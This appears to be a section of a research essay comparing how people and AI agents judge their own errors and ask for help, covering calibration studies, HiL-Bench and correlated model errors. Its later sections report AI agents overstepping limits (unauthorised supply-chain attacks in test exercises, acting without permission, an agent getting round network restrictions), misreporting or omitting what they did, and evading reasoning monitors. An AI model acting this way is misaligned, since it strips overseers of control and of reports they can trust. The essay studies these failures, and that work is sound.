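Whatever the cause, if these residents had used their overall self-ratings to decide whether to ask for help, the weakest would have asked only slightly more often than the strongest. The surgeons who watched the videos also scored how independently each resident had worked, with 5 meaning that the resident needed no spoken instructions. The strongest group averaged 5 and the weakest 3.4. Needing instructions during the operation had just given the weakest residents a strong hint that they lacked skill, but they still rated themselves almost as highly as the strongest. The independence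 scores don't show whether the residents had asked for the instructions or the surgeon had offered them.

### People who consult well

In some studies, people ask for help at roughly the right times. Most participants in the experiments with dots and colours asked more often when they were unsure, and in Schulz and colleagues' study they also asked more often when they were wrong. The conditions were favourable, since the extra information always helped and nobody thought less of participants for wanting it.

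Some professionals do well too. Aiyer and colleagues describe a study of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Those whose confidence was closer to their true accuracy were more likely to request further tests when they were unsure. They resemble Doctor B, who has a realistic idea of her chance of being wrong and acts on it. Pathologists may also find it easier to act on their doubts because they can order another test without admitting those doubts to a senior colleague.

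In another study in the review, experienced clinicians' first diagnoses were no more accurate than those of less experienced clinicians, but the experienced clinicians were more willing to request further information and change their minds. If that information is good, they can end up with better diagnoses. Experience may therefore make people better at seeking review without making them better at the task itself.

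Training may help people notice when a decision is doubtful. Aiyer and colleagues found that feedback during a training period can improve clinicians' calibration, and that asking them to consider other diagnoses improved their calibration and accuracy. Telling them to reflect on their decision, without saying how, did not seem to improve either.

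## How well AI systems recognise their own limits

An AI agent that decides for itself when to escalate needs an estimate of its chance of being wrong, as the consultation rule requires. Most such agents run on a language model, a program that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Operators can get a confidence level from a language model in three main ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

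### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer is right.

Before a language model produces each word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the operator can also check how probable the words of its answer were.

The last way is for the operator to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. The answers can differ because models usually choose their words partly at random.

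Suppose a model reasons through a yes-or-no question, answers "yes" and states that it is 95% sure. The word "yes" had a probability of 99% when the model produced it, because the reasoning before it had already reached that answer. But when the operator runs the question ten times, the model answers "yes" only seven times, which leaves the operator with three confidence levels for one answer: 95%, 99% and 70%.

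Measures of a model's confidence disagree because each depends on something besides whether the answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a stated probability is just more text. Training teaches a model how people express confidence, which may have little to do with how often the model's own answers are right.

The probabilities a model assigns to words depend on phrasing. A model may split its probability between "Brasília" and "The capital is Brasília", which makes both look doubtful although they are the same answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that training a model on people's ratings of its answers distorts these probabilities. Many companies don't let customers see the probabilities.

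Comparing a model's repeated answers does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The schoolchildren who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger make the same kind of mistake.

An operator can correct for a model's overconfidence by testing it on questions with known answers. If 80% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, the operator can treat 95% confidence as 80%. This improves calibration, but it can't reveal which errors the model fails to recognise, and the correction may stop working when the questions change.

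### Language models and people on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared five language models, all now old, with people. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used logical rules to turn them into yes-or-no questions. One rule is that if a statement is true, its negation is false. For example, Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, so the statement that he won it is false. Other rules combined several facts. Because a program generated the questions, they were probably not in the models' training data, so the models probably had to reason out the answers.

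Each model answered about 10,000 questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. People recruited online each did the same for ten questions from a subset of 2,000. The last two columns of the table come from straight lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to confidence and accuracy.

| | Right answers | Average confidence | Right when 100% sure | Right when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
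| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 83% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 65% | 58% |
| People | 66% | 70% | 81% | about 76% |

People were about as accurate as the mid-ranking models and far less overconfident. They were also much more willing to express doubt. They gave nearly 35% of their answers a 50% chance of being right, and 54% of those answers were right. The models' confidence rarely moved far from its average, and small drops in confidence came with large drops in accuracy.

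Sun and colleagues call this steep drop "a stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect". They suggest that a person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that she knows little Roman history, whereas a model cannot detect what its training data left out. They add that the effect is stronger in the more advanced models, whose accuracy drops most steeply.

But the drop is steep mainly because the models used a narrow range of confidence levels. For a given correlation, the slope is steeper when confidence varies less, and GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. If it had ranked its answers in the same order but spread its confidence three times as widely, its slope would have fallen from 2.6 to about 0.9, close to that of a well-calibrated person, with no change in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

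A steep slope can even be useful, because an operator who knows that GPT-4o is right only 54% of the time when it states 90% confidence can have someone review every answer below, say, 95%. In the quiz example, a teacher could likewise find Ben's mistakes despite his inflated confidence. GPT-4o's confidence would be a much worse guide to its mistakes than Ben's, since it explained only 7% of the variation in whether its answers were right.

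The comparison between models looks more like the Dunning–Kruger pattern. GPT-3.5 did worst and overestimated its accuracy by 59 percentage points, while o1 did best and overestimated by 22. Each model answered 10,000 questions, so luck can't explain the overconfidence. But four of the five models gave an average confidence of 94% or 95%, however well they did. If every model gives the same estimate, the least accurate one must overestimate the most. This is the regression objection, and it doesn't require weak models to be especially bad at judging their own accuracy.

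The dual-burden account holds only if the weak models were worse at judging single answers, and there is slight evidence that they were. Confidence explained about 1% of the variation in correctness for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2, against 7% or 8% for the other three models. Lower accuracy can't fully explain this gap, because Llama 3.2 was almost as accurate as Llama 3.1. But this is one comparison between two models, and it points the opposite way from the claim that advanced models have the stronger effect. The study is therefore good evidence that these models were overconfident, but not that they showed the Dunning–Kruger effect.

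GPT-3.5 also shows how little agreement among repeated answers can mean. It got 35% of yes-or-no questions right, which is worse than tossing a coin, so it must have been making some systematic mistake. Yet when Sun and colleagues repeated the questions, fewer than 2% of its answers changed each time. (How often answers change also depends on how much randomness the settings allow.)

People and models were unsure about different questions, with a correlation of only .08 between their average confidence levels, so a reviewer may well be able to answer questions the model can't. But in a second experiment, seeing a model's answer increased people's overconfidence by 4.2 points, and seeing its stated confidence as well increased it by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

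### The claim about code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and compared each model's average confidence with the share of questions it got right. In its graphs, weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were the most overconfident, and overconfidence was highest for rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

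This pattern, too, can arise if a model's confidence is the same for every question. A model that always states 90% confidence will look 40 points overconfident in a language where it gets half the questions right, and 5 points underconfident in one where it gets 95% right. The study acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical. It didn't test whether the models' confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers in the rare languages, as the dual-burden account predicts.

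The study's statistics have more basic problems. Its tables report a correlation of about +.78 between overestimation and performance, which would mean that overestimation was greater for the *better* models and languages. One passage in the text also states this, contradicting the study's conclusion.

The measure of overestimation in those tables is also odd. It is the difference between a model's stated confidence and a second score, based on asking the model which of two questions it was more confident about. Its choices were used to rank the questions, much as game results are used to rank chess players, and the rankings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of getting the question right, so the difference doesn't measure overconfidence.

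The tables give the same correlations and p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. With only six models, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about .07, but the study reports one below .0000001. The tables therefore can't support the graphs, though the graphs may still be right.

### What 2026 studies found

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from the US law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. The researchers think regression to the mean is the simplest explanation for this pattern in people, and they expected to find the pattern in any model whose confidence only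 loosely follows its accuracy.

In one test, Michael and colleagues gave a model a person's sex and current age, asked it to guess the age at which that person would die, and asked for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true probability, so they knew exactly how hard each question was.

Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was 80% confident on average. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, as it would if its confidence never changed. In the five models designed to reason at length before answering, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points for every point of added difficulty. Those models were also well calibrated overall, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. So the pattern labelled Dunning–Kruger in older models nearly disappears in some models when their confidence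 responds to difficulty, at least on a task where the difficulty is easy to see.

The best models of early 2026 did well on harder questions too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. Some were unanswerable except by luck, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

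(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better, and five of the 15 models scored worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, despite being newer than several of the other models. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

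Results for models from mid-2026 depend heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and 82% right, with confidence above 90% on almost all its answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material.

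But in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while other models were overconfident by up to 29 points. A customer who had read only one of these two studies would misjudge how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on the other task.

Good average calibration doesn't guarantee sensitivity either, as Anna's quiz showed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models were more confident when they correctly identified which text a teenager had written. Five were either no more confident when right or more confident when wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so a high confidence rating mostly reflected which model had given it. However, this was a case study of one unusual task. In the portrait study, which had one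 group of models for June 2026 and another for July, the models whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones were in the July group.

Training may be one cause of overconfidence. Developers train models both by having them imitate example answers and by rewarding them for good answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research by Xie and colleagues which found that imitation tends to produce calibrated confidence, while rewards make models overconfident.

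### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent at work has to notice when it lacks information and ask for it, as well as estimate its confidence in an answer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 tasks that involved repairing software or writing a database query. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of "quick".

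The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague was a separate language model that supplied the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows the share of gaps each agent asked about and the share of its questions that were irrelevant.

| Model | Queries: gaps asked about | Queries: irrelevant questions | Software: gaps asked about | Software: irrelevant questions |
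|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 45% | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 46% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 64% | 36% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 46% | 35% | 74% |

When the agents had all the information, they solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved at most 39% of the query tasks and 9% of the software tasks.

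That collapse is partly due to compounding, because an agent had to close every gap to succeed. If it has a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four only 14% of the time. The rates for single gaps are therefore a better measure of judgement, and they are still poor. The figures for irrelevant questions may overstate the problem, since the simulated colleague would also have dismissed a sensible question about something that wasn't on its list. Every task had something missing, so the results don't show how often agents interrupt people when nothing is missing.

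Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written request for a query but no access to the database, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent that asks all its questions before starting work would miss most of what it needs to know.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found a similar weakness in planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. Agents asked questions but could barely tell which ones were worth asking. The tasks left out some facts that would have changed the best plan and other, similarly worded facts that would not. Agents uncovered 39–52% of the first kind and 32–41% of the second.

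Neither study had people do the agents' task, so there is no human rate to compare with. In a distantly similar task, the Dutch and American medical residents who diagnosed written cases wanted extra resources only slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

In the planning study, real people answered the agent. After it proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. The colleague in HiL-Bench always supplied the missing information when the question was on target, so agents that ask real people will probably gain less from asking than agents did in HiL-Bench.

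### Calibration and good questions

There is little evidence that better calibration leads to better requests for help, although one would expect it to. In ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score. In HiL-Bench they also asked about more gaps than the two GPT models did. This is weak evidence of a link, because ConfidenceBench didn't include those two GPT models, and the older GPT-5, which it did include, scored only slightly worse than the leaders.

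Of the two leaders, Gemini asked many more irrelevant questions than Claude on queries, while Claude asked many more on software. If confidence on quiz questions determined how well a model asks for help, two models with the same score should not differ so much, and neither should vary so much between kinds of task.

A likely reason is that a quiz supplies the question, so the model only has to judge an answer it has already given. In HiL-Bench, an agent that never notices that "quick" is undefined has no particular answer to be unsure about. It resembles the Boggle players whose self-ratings did not account for the words they had missed.

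Training on the asking itself seems more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. If q is the chance that a question is relevant, asking pays when

0.3 × q > 0.1 × (1 − q)

which means whenever q is above 25%. A further reward for the share of gaps found made asking more attractive still. This works like lowering the cost of consulting in the consultation rule.

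The trained model asked about more gaps, and its questions were more relevant. It probably got better at recognising gaps or at wording its questions, since we would expect more irrelevant questions if it had only become more likely to ask. Training on queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind, but the result suggests that the larger models ask poor questions at least partly because of how developers train them.

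### Three reasons an agent doesn't ask

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete its inactive customer accounts. The agent deletes every account that nobody has used for 90 days, without asking anyone. There are at least three explanations.

- It never detected a problem. It took "inactive" to mean 90 days and didn't register that the company might mean something else.
- It detected the problem and carried on. Its reasoning notes that "inactive" is undefined, but its training or instructions favour finishing the job over interrupting people, so it picks 90 days and continues.
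- It exceeded its authority knowingly. The company had said that a manager must approve any deletion. The agent's reasoning mentions this rule, and it deletes the accounts anyway.

The customers lose their accounts in all three cases, but the remedies are different. Better calibration might help an agent that doesn't detect problems, if it is at least slightly less confident when it is wrong. An agent that carries on despite its doubts already has the information it needs and has to act on it.

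Neither remedy would stop an agent that knowingly exceeds its authority. The agent may be 99% sure that the deletion will work, and be right. Under the consultation rule, it decides whether to seek review by weighing the chance of an error and the harm an error would do, but it needs approval for this deletion even if there is no error to find.

Trinh and colleagues found signs that models fail both to detect uncertainty and to act on it when they do. They had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs, and giving them someone to ask made little difference because they seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the problem more often but did not always act on it. In one category of its failures, those the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the request, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning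 that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway 45% of the time.

Such an agent resembles Schulz and colleagues' dogmatic participants, who had doubts but didn't act on them. Trinh and colleagues blame the way developers test agents. Most tests reward only finished work, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asked. If asking earns nothing and a guess might, the agent does better by guessing, however unsure it is. Their explanation is plausible, and the Qwen experiment supports it, but the classification can't show why Claude submitted its work in any particular run.

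The clearest evidence of agents knowingly exceeding their authority comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, attacking its target through software the target relied on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

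OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the institute warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. An agent that believes it is in a simulation might treat a restriction as part of a game. But Astra recognised the restriction in its reasoning, so a failure to detect it can't explain those runs.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October for complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

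CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that, in tests, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and did so more than its predecessor.

This could illustrate any of the three failures. GPT-6.1 Astra may not have detected that it needed permission. It may have detected this but continued because its training favoured persistence. Or it may have recognised that the action was outside its authority and taken it anyway. The public accounts don't include the model's reasoning or say how often it failed to request permission, and either would help distinguish the three explanations.

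Training for persistence may have played a part. The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it remains hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. An agent trained not to give up may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. But this is a guess, as OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

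The misreporting looks more like a sign of knowing overreach, since an agent that hides an action has presumably recognised that someone would object. But a model that has taken hundreds of steps may instead have summarised them badly, as it might summarise someone else's work badly.

Incidents with other models don't settle the matter either. The AI Security Institute's results show that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes overstepped knowingly. This makes the same failure more likely in its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but doesn't prove it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

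OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reviewers need to know about these obstacles, so better detection is of little use if the agent doesn't report what it finds.

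GPT-6.2 Astra was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Researchers rely on that reasoning to tell whether an agent that broke a restriction had missed it or had noticed it and gone ahead. This will become harder if models get better at keeping what they noticed out of their written reasoning.

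## Whether human practice is a fit standard for AI agents

AI agents often fail to ask for help when they should. People do too, yet organisations let doctors, engineers and accountants decide for themselves when to consult someone. Human practice might therefore serve as a benchmark, and an operator could let an agent decide for itself once it consults as well as a professional does. Human practice might also serve as a warning, because people miss their own errors for reasons that apply to any person or AI agent with limited knowledge.

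### The benchmark argument

The case for a benchmark has three premises.

1. Organisations trust professionals to decide when to consult.
2. The harm that results is tolerable.
3. An agent that consults as well as professionals do, on the same decisions, does no more harm than they do.

If all three are true, an organisation that lets professionals decide when to seek review has no good reason to refuse the agent the same discretion. "Consults as well" must mean that the agent leaves no more harmful errors unreviewed than the professionals do and takes up no more of the reviewers' time. Without the limit on reviewers' time, an agent could pass by asking about everything.

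The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the agent to recognise all its errors, which no professional can do. The internists who diagnosed written cases, for example, generally didn't ask for more consultations on the hard ones. If hospitals can accept that, it seems unreasonable to demand much more of AI agents.

But hospitals don't rely on those doctors' judgement alone. Regulators license doctors, senior colleagues supervise them and courts can hold them liable. Other people also see much of their work before it affects a patient. Suppose the doctors in a hospital make 100 dangerous errors a year that they don't think to ask about. Pharmacists, nurses and senior doctors catch 80 of them, and the hospital considers the other 20 tolerable. If an agent judges when to ask for review exactly as well as the doctors do, but acts on its decisions at once, all 100 errors reach patients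 and it does five times as much harm.

A defender of the benchmark can reply that the hospital should give the agent the same safeguards as a doctor. It can test the agent before using it, have the pharmacist check its prescriptions, and make the company that runs it pay for mistakes. This is a good reply, but it depends on accepting that consulting well is not enough. Some of the safeguards are also hard to reproduce. A pharmacist who checks 100 prescriptions a day can't check the 10,000 that an agent might write. Liability makes a doctor careful because she could lose her career, but an agent has no career, so liability can only make the company more careful about how it builds and uses the agent.

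Hospitals may also tolerate doctors' errors for lack of a better option, since they can't staff every ward with senior doctors all night. But a hospital considering an agent can have a person approve each decision, or carry on without the agent. So the harm it accepts from doctors isn't automatically acceptable from an agent.

### A thousand copies of one decider

Even in the same surroundings, an agent that judges when to consult as well as a doctor does could do more harm than doctors do, because operators can run many copies of it. Suppose that each week 1,000 hospitals face a new kind of decision that needs review, and the doctor in each hospital has a 5% chance of not noticing that it does. If the doctors' misses are independent, about 50 doctors will miss it each week, and almost always between 30 and 70.

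Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model, and that each week's decision has a 5% chance of falling into a blind spot the copies share. On average, all 1,000 copies will miss something in one week out of 20, and none will in the other 19.

The average is 50 misses a week in both cases, so a test that measured only the average would rate the agent and the doctors as equal. They are equal in the long run if each miss harms one patient and nobody can undo the harm. But suppose a specialist team can correct up to 100 misses a week. The team can correct all the doctors' misses, but when the copies fail, it leaves 900 patients without help, which averages 45 a week. Second opinions also lose their value, because the copy at another hospital has the same blind spot.

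Copies of a model don't always make the same mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that language models had answered wrongly and had each model answer them 15 more times. Some wrong answers varied, as the mistakes of independent doctors would, while others were the same every time. Across nine models of different sizes from two families, the larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same trend, a growing share of their remaining errors will be ones that every copy makes. However, copies at work face different patients and different wordings, so they would probably agree less than in this test.

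Using different models in different hospitals helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. We would expect a figure above 33%, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. It is more worrying that accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

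Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this kind of overlap into an effective number of independent deciders:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine deciders count as nine independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, and as only one if their errors are perfectly correlated. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 language problems, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was .39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

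At that correlation, 1,000 models would count as fewer than three independent ones. If misses in the 1,000 hospitals were correlated this strongly, the weekly number of misses would have a standard deviation of about 136, compared with 7 for the independent doctors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models counted as about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training does not remove the shared errors.

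How excessive this overlap is depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models can agree more than chance would predict because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Kohli grouped the problems by difficulty and found that difficulty explained at most 14% of that gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a problem, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

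Forecasts give weaker evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions were correlated at .74 to .82. But if two good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both will have large errors, even if they reasoned independently.

People share blind spots too. Doctors, for example, learn from the same textbooks. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8, which suggests that people's errors overlap, though less than the models' do. That comparison is biased in people's favour, because people supplied the answers counted as correct. None of these studies measured whether models fail to ask for review in the same cases, which matters most here.

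When copies of an AI agent share a blind spot, the developer may be able to correct them all at once, whereas hospitals would have to retrain their doctors one by one. This advantage is greatest when someone discovers the error quickly, because every copy keeps repeating it until then.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. A hospital that compares its agent only with its own doctors won't see this problem. A fair benchmark would therefore compare all the copies of an agent with all the professionals they would replace.

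### The warning argument

The case for treating human practice as a warning starts from what it takes to notice a problem.

1. Recognising that a decision needs review takes some knowledge of what could be wrong with it.
2. An agent makes many of its errors because it lacks knowledge.
3. So the agent will often lack the knowledge it needs to recognise that those decisions need review.
4. So it will fail to ask in the cases that matter most.

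This resembles the dual-burden account but assumes less. The warning would still apply if everyone had equal insight and the Dunning–Kruger pattern were entirely an artifact, because limited information is enough to make people miss their mistakes. The strong performer in the earlier example made perfect use of her evidence but still left almost half of her mistakes unchecked, because the evidence pointed clearly to the wrong answer.

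One objection is that a person can recognise the need for review without knowing much about the subject. A clerk who can't read Hungarian knows that he should send a Hungarian contract to a translator. Ignorance is most dangerous when there is no sign of it, and an agent can often look for signs such as a missing definition or conflicting instructions. The objection weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the agents in HiL-Bench often failed to ask about missing definitions.

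Another objection is that the errors an agent fails to notice may not be the ones that matter most, since many of them will be trivial. An agent can also recognise that deleting a database is serious even if it sees nothing wrong with its plan, and its operator can require approval for every deletion, whatever the agent thinks.

This objection defeats the argument as stated, but a narrower conclusion still holds. Once an agent has asked for every review it thinks worthwhile, the remaining errors are the ones it didn't suspect enough to ask about. If those errors are blind spots, making the agent ask more readily won't target them in particular.

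The repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied show how hard such mistakes can be to detect. They tried several ways of telling a model's wrong answers from its right ones. The table gives their results for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on science questions. Each figure is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so a coin toss would score 50%.

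| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's repeated answers | 88% | 46% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 76% | 63% |
| A detector trained on the model's internal activity | 92% | 79% |
| The same detector combined with one trained on a second model's activity | 94% | 87% |

Comparing answers was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers had picked them for the agreement between answers. The other methods also did worse on these errors, even though the selection did not work against them. But 79% is still far better than chance, so the model's internal activity contained some sign of errors that its repeated answers did not reveal. An operator may be able to use that sign even if the agent doesn't.

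### Testing an agent from outside

An operator can also measure an agent's error rate much more precisely than a hospital can measure a doctor's. Suppose a supervisor checks 50 of a doctor's decisions and finds three mistakes. The doctor's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. If an agent makes 600 mistakes in 10,000 test cases, its true error rate on cases of that kind is very probably between 5.5% and 6.5%. Copies of an agent tend to fail together because they are the same, but this also makes them easier to test, since the result for one applies to all.

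Using test results to decide which questions need review is the best reply to the warning, because the agent no longer has to identify its own limits. Suppose tests show that an agent gets 30% of questions about Portuguese tax wrong but is as confident in those answers as in any others. The operator can send every question about Portuguese tax to an accountant, even though the agent still can't detect the errors in its answers.

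The operator can also use outcomes to decide how confident the agent must be to act alone. Kohli mentions one such system, Trust-or-Escalate, in which Jung and colleagues use a single model's confidence to decide which cases go to a person, with mathematical guarantees. Such guarantees normally hold only if new cases resemble those the researchers used to set the threshold.

Random tests can miss rare kinds of decision. If a kind of decision comes up once in 10,000 cases, a random test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of not including it, but an agent that makes a million decisions a year will meet it about 100 times. Someone must also know the right answers to the test cases, which is difficult if the agent does work that few people can check. And an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, as the AI Security Institute warned about GPT-6 Astra.

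The last row of the table suggests that a separate AI system can catch some of the errors that testing misses. Tan and colleagues also looked at the questions on which one model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave the same wrong answer every time. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Kim and colleagues found a higher rate of agreement, 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% figure has no such restriction, and Llama, which is much larger than Qwen, probably got many of the questions right.

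Both findings matter when an operator chooses a checker. Suppose an agent gets 100 questions wrong, and the checker gets 40 of the same questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 40, the checker approves 24 of the agent's errors. If the checker had picked at random among three wrong options, it would have approved about 13. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models because of such shared errors, especially when the models come from the same company.

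An operator should therefore prefer a checker from another company and test it on the agent's own errors, since high overall accuracy doesn't show that it will catch them. Adding more checkers soon stops helping. In Kohli's study, five models provided 90% of the effective independence of all nine.

### Whether the human reviewer is better placed

Asking a person for review helps only if that person can spot what the agent missed. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), people had to decide whether to accept an AI system's answers, which is close to a reviewer's task.

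In the first study, 246 people in the United States worked through 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. They had to consult it at least once per problem, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. In the second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without it, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

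| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores considerably, but they still overestimated them by almost four points. Aalto University, where the researchers work, announced the results under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The second study doesn't support that title, because people who worked without AI overestimated themselves just as much. ChatGPT improved people's answers but not their judgement of how well they had done. This comparison is more trustworthy if chance decided who used ChatGPT, and RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* reports that the journal version, published in 2026, describes the second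 study as randomised.

Participants did not, on average, improve ChatGPT's answers by reviewing them. ChatGPT alone scored 13.65, slightly more than the people who used it. In the second study, 59% of the people who used ChatGPT beat its average score, but someone who copied its answers would also do so about half the time by chance.

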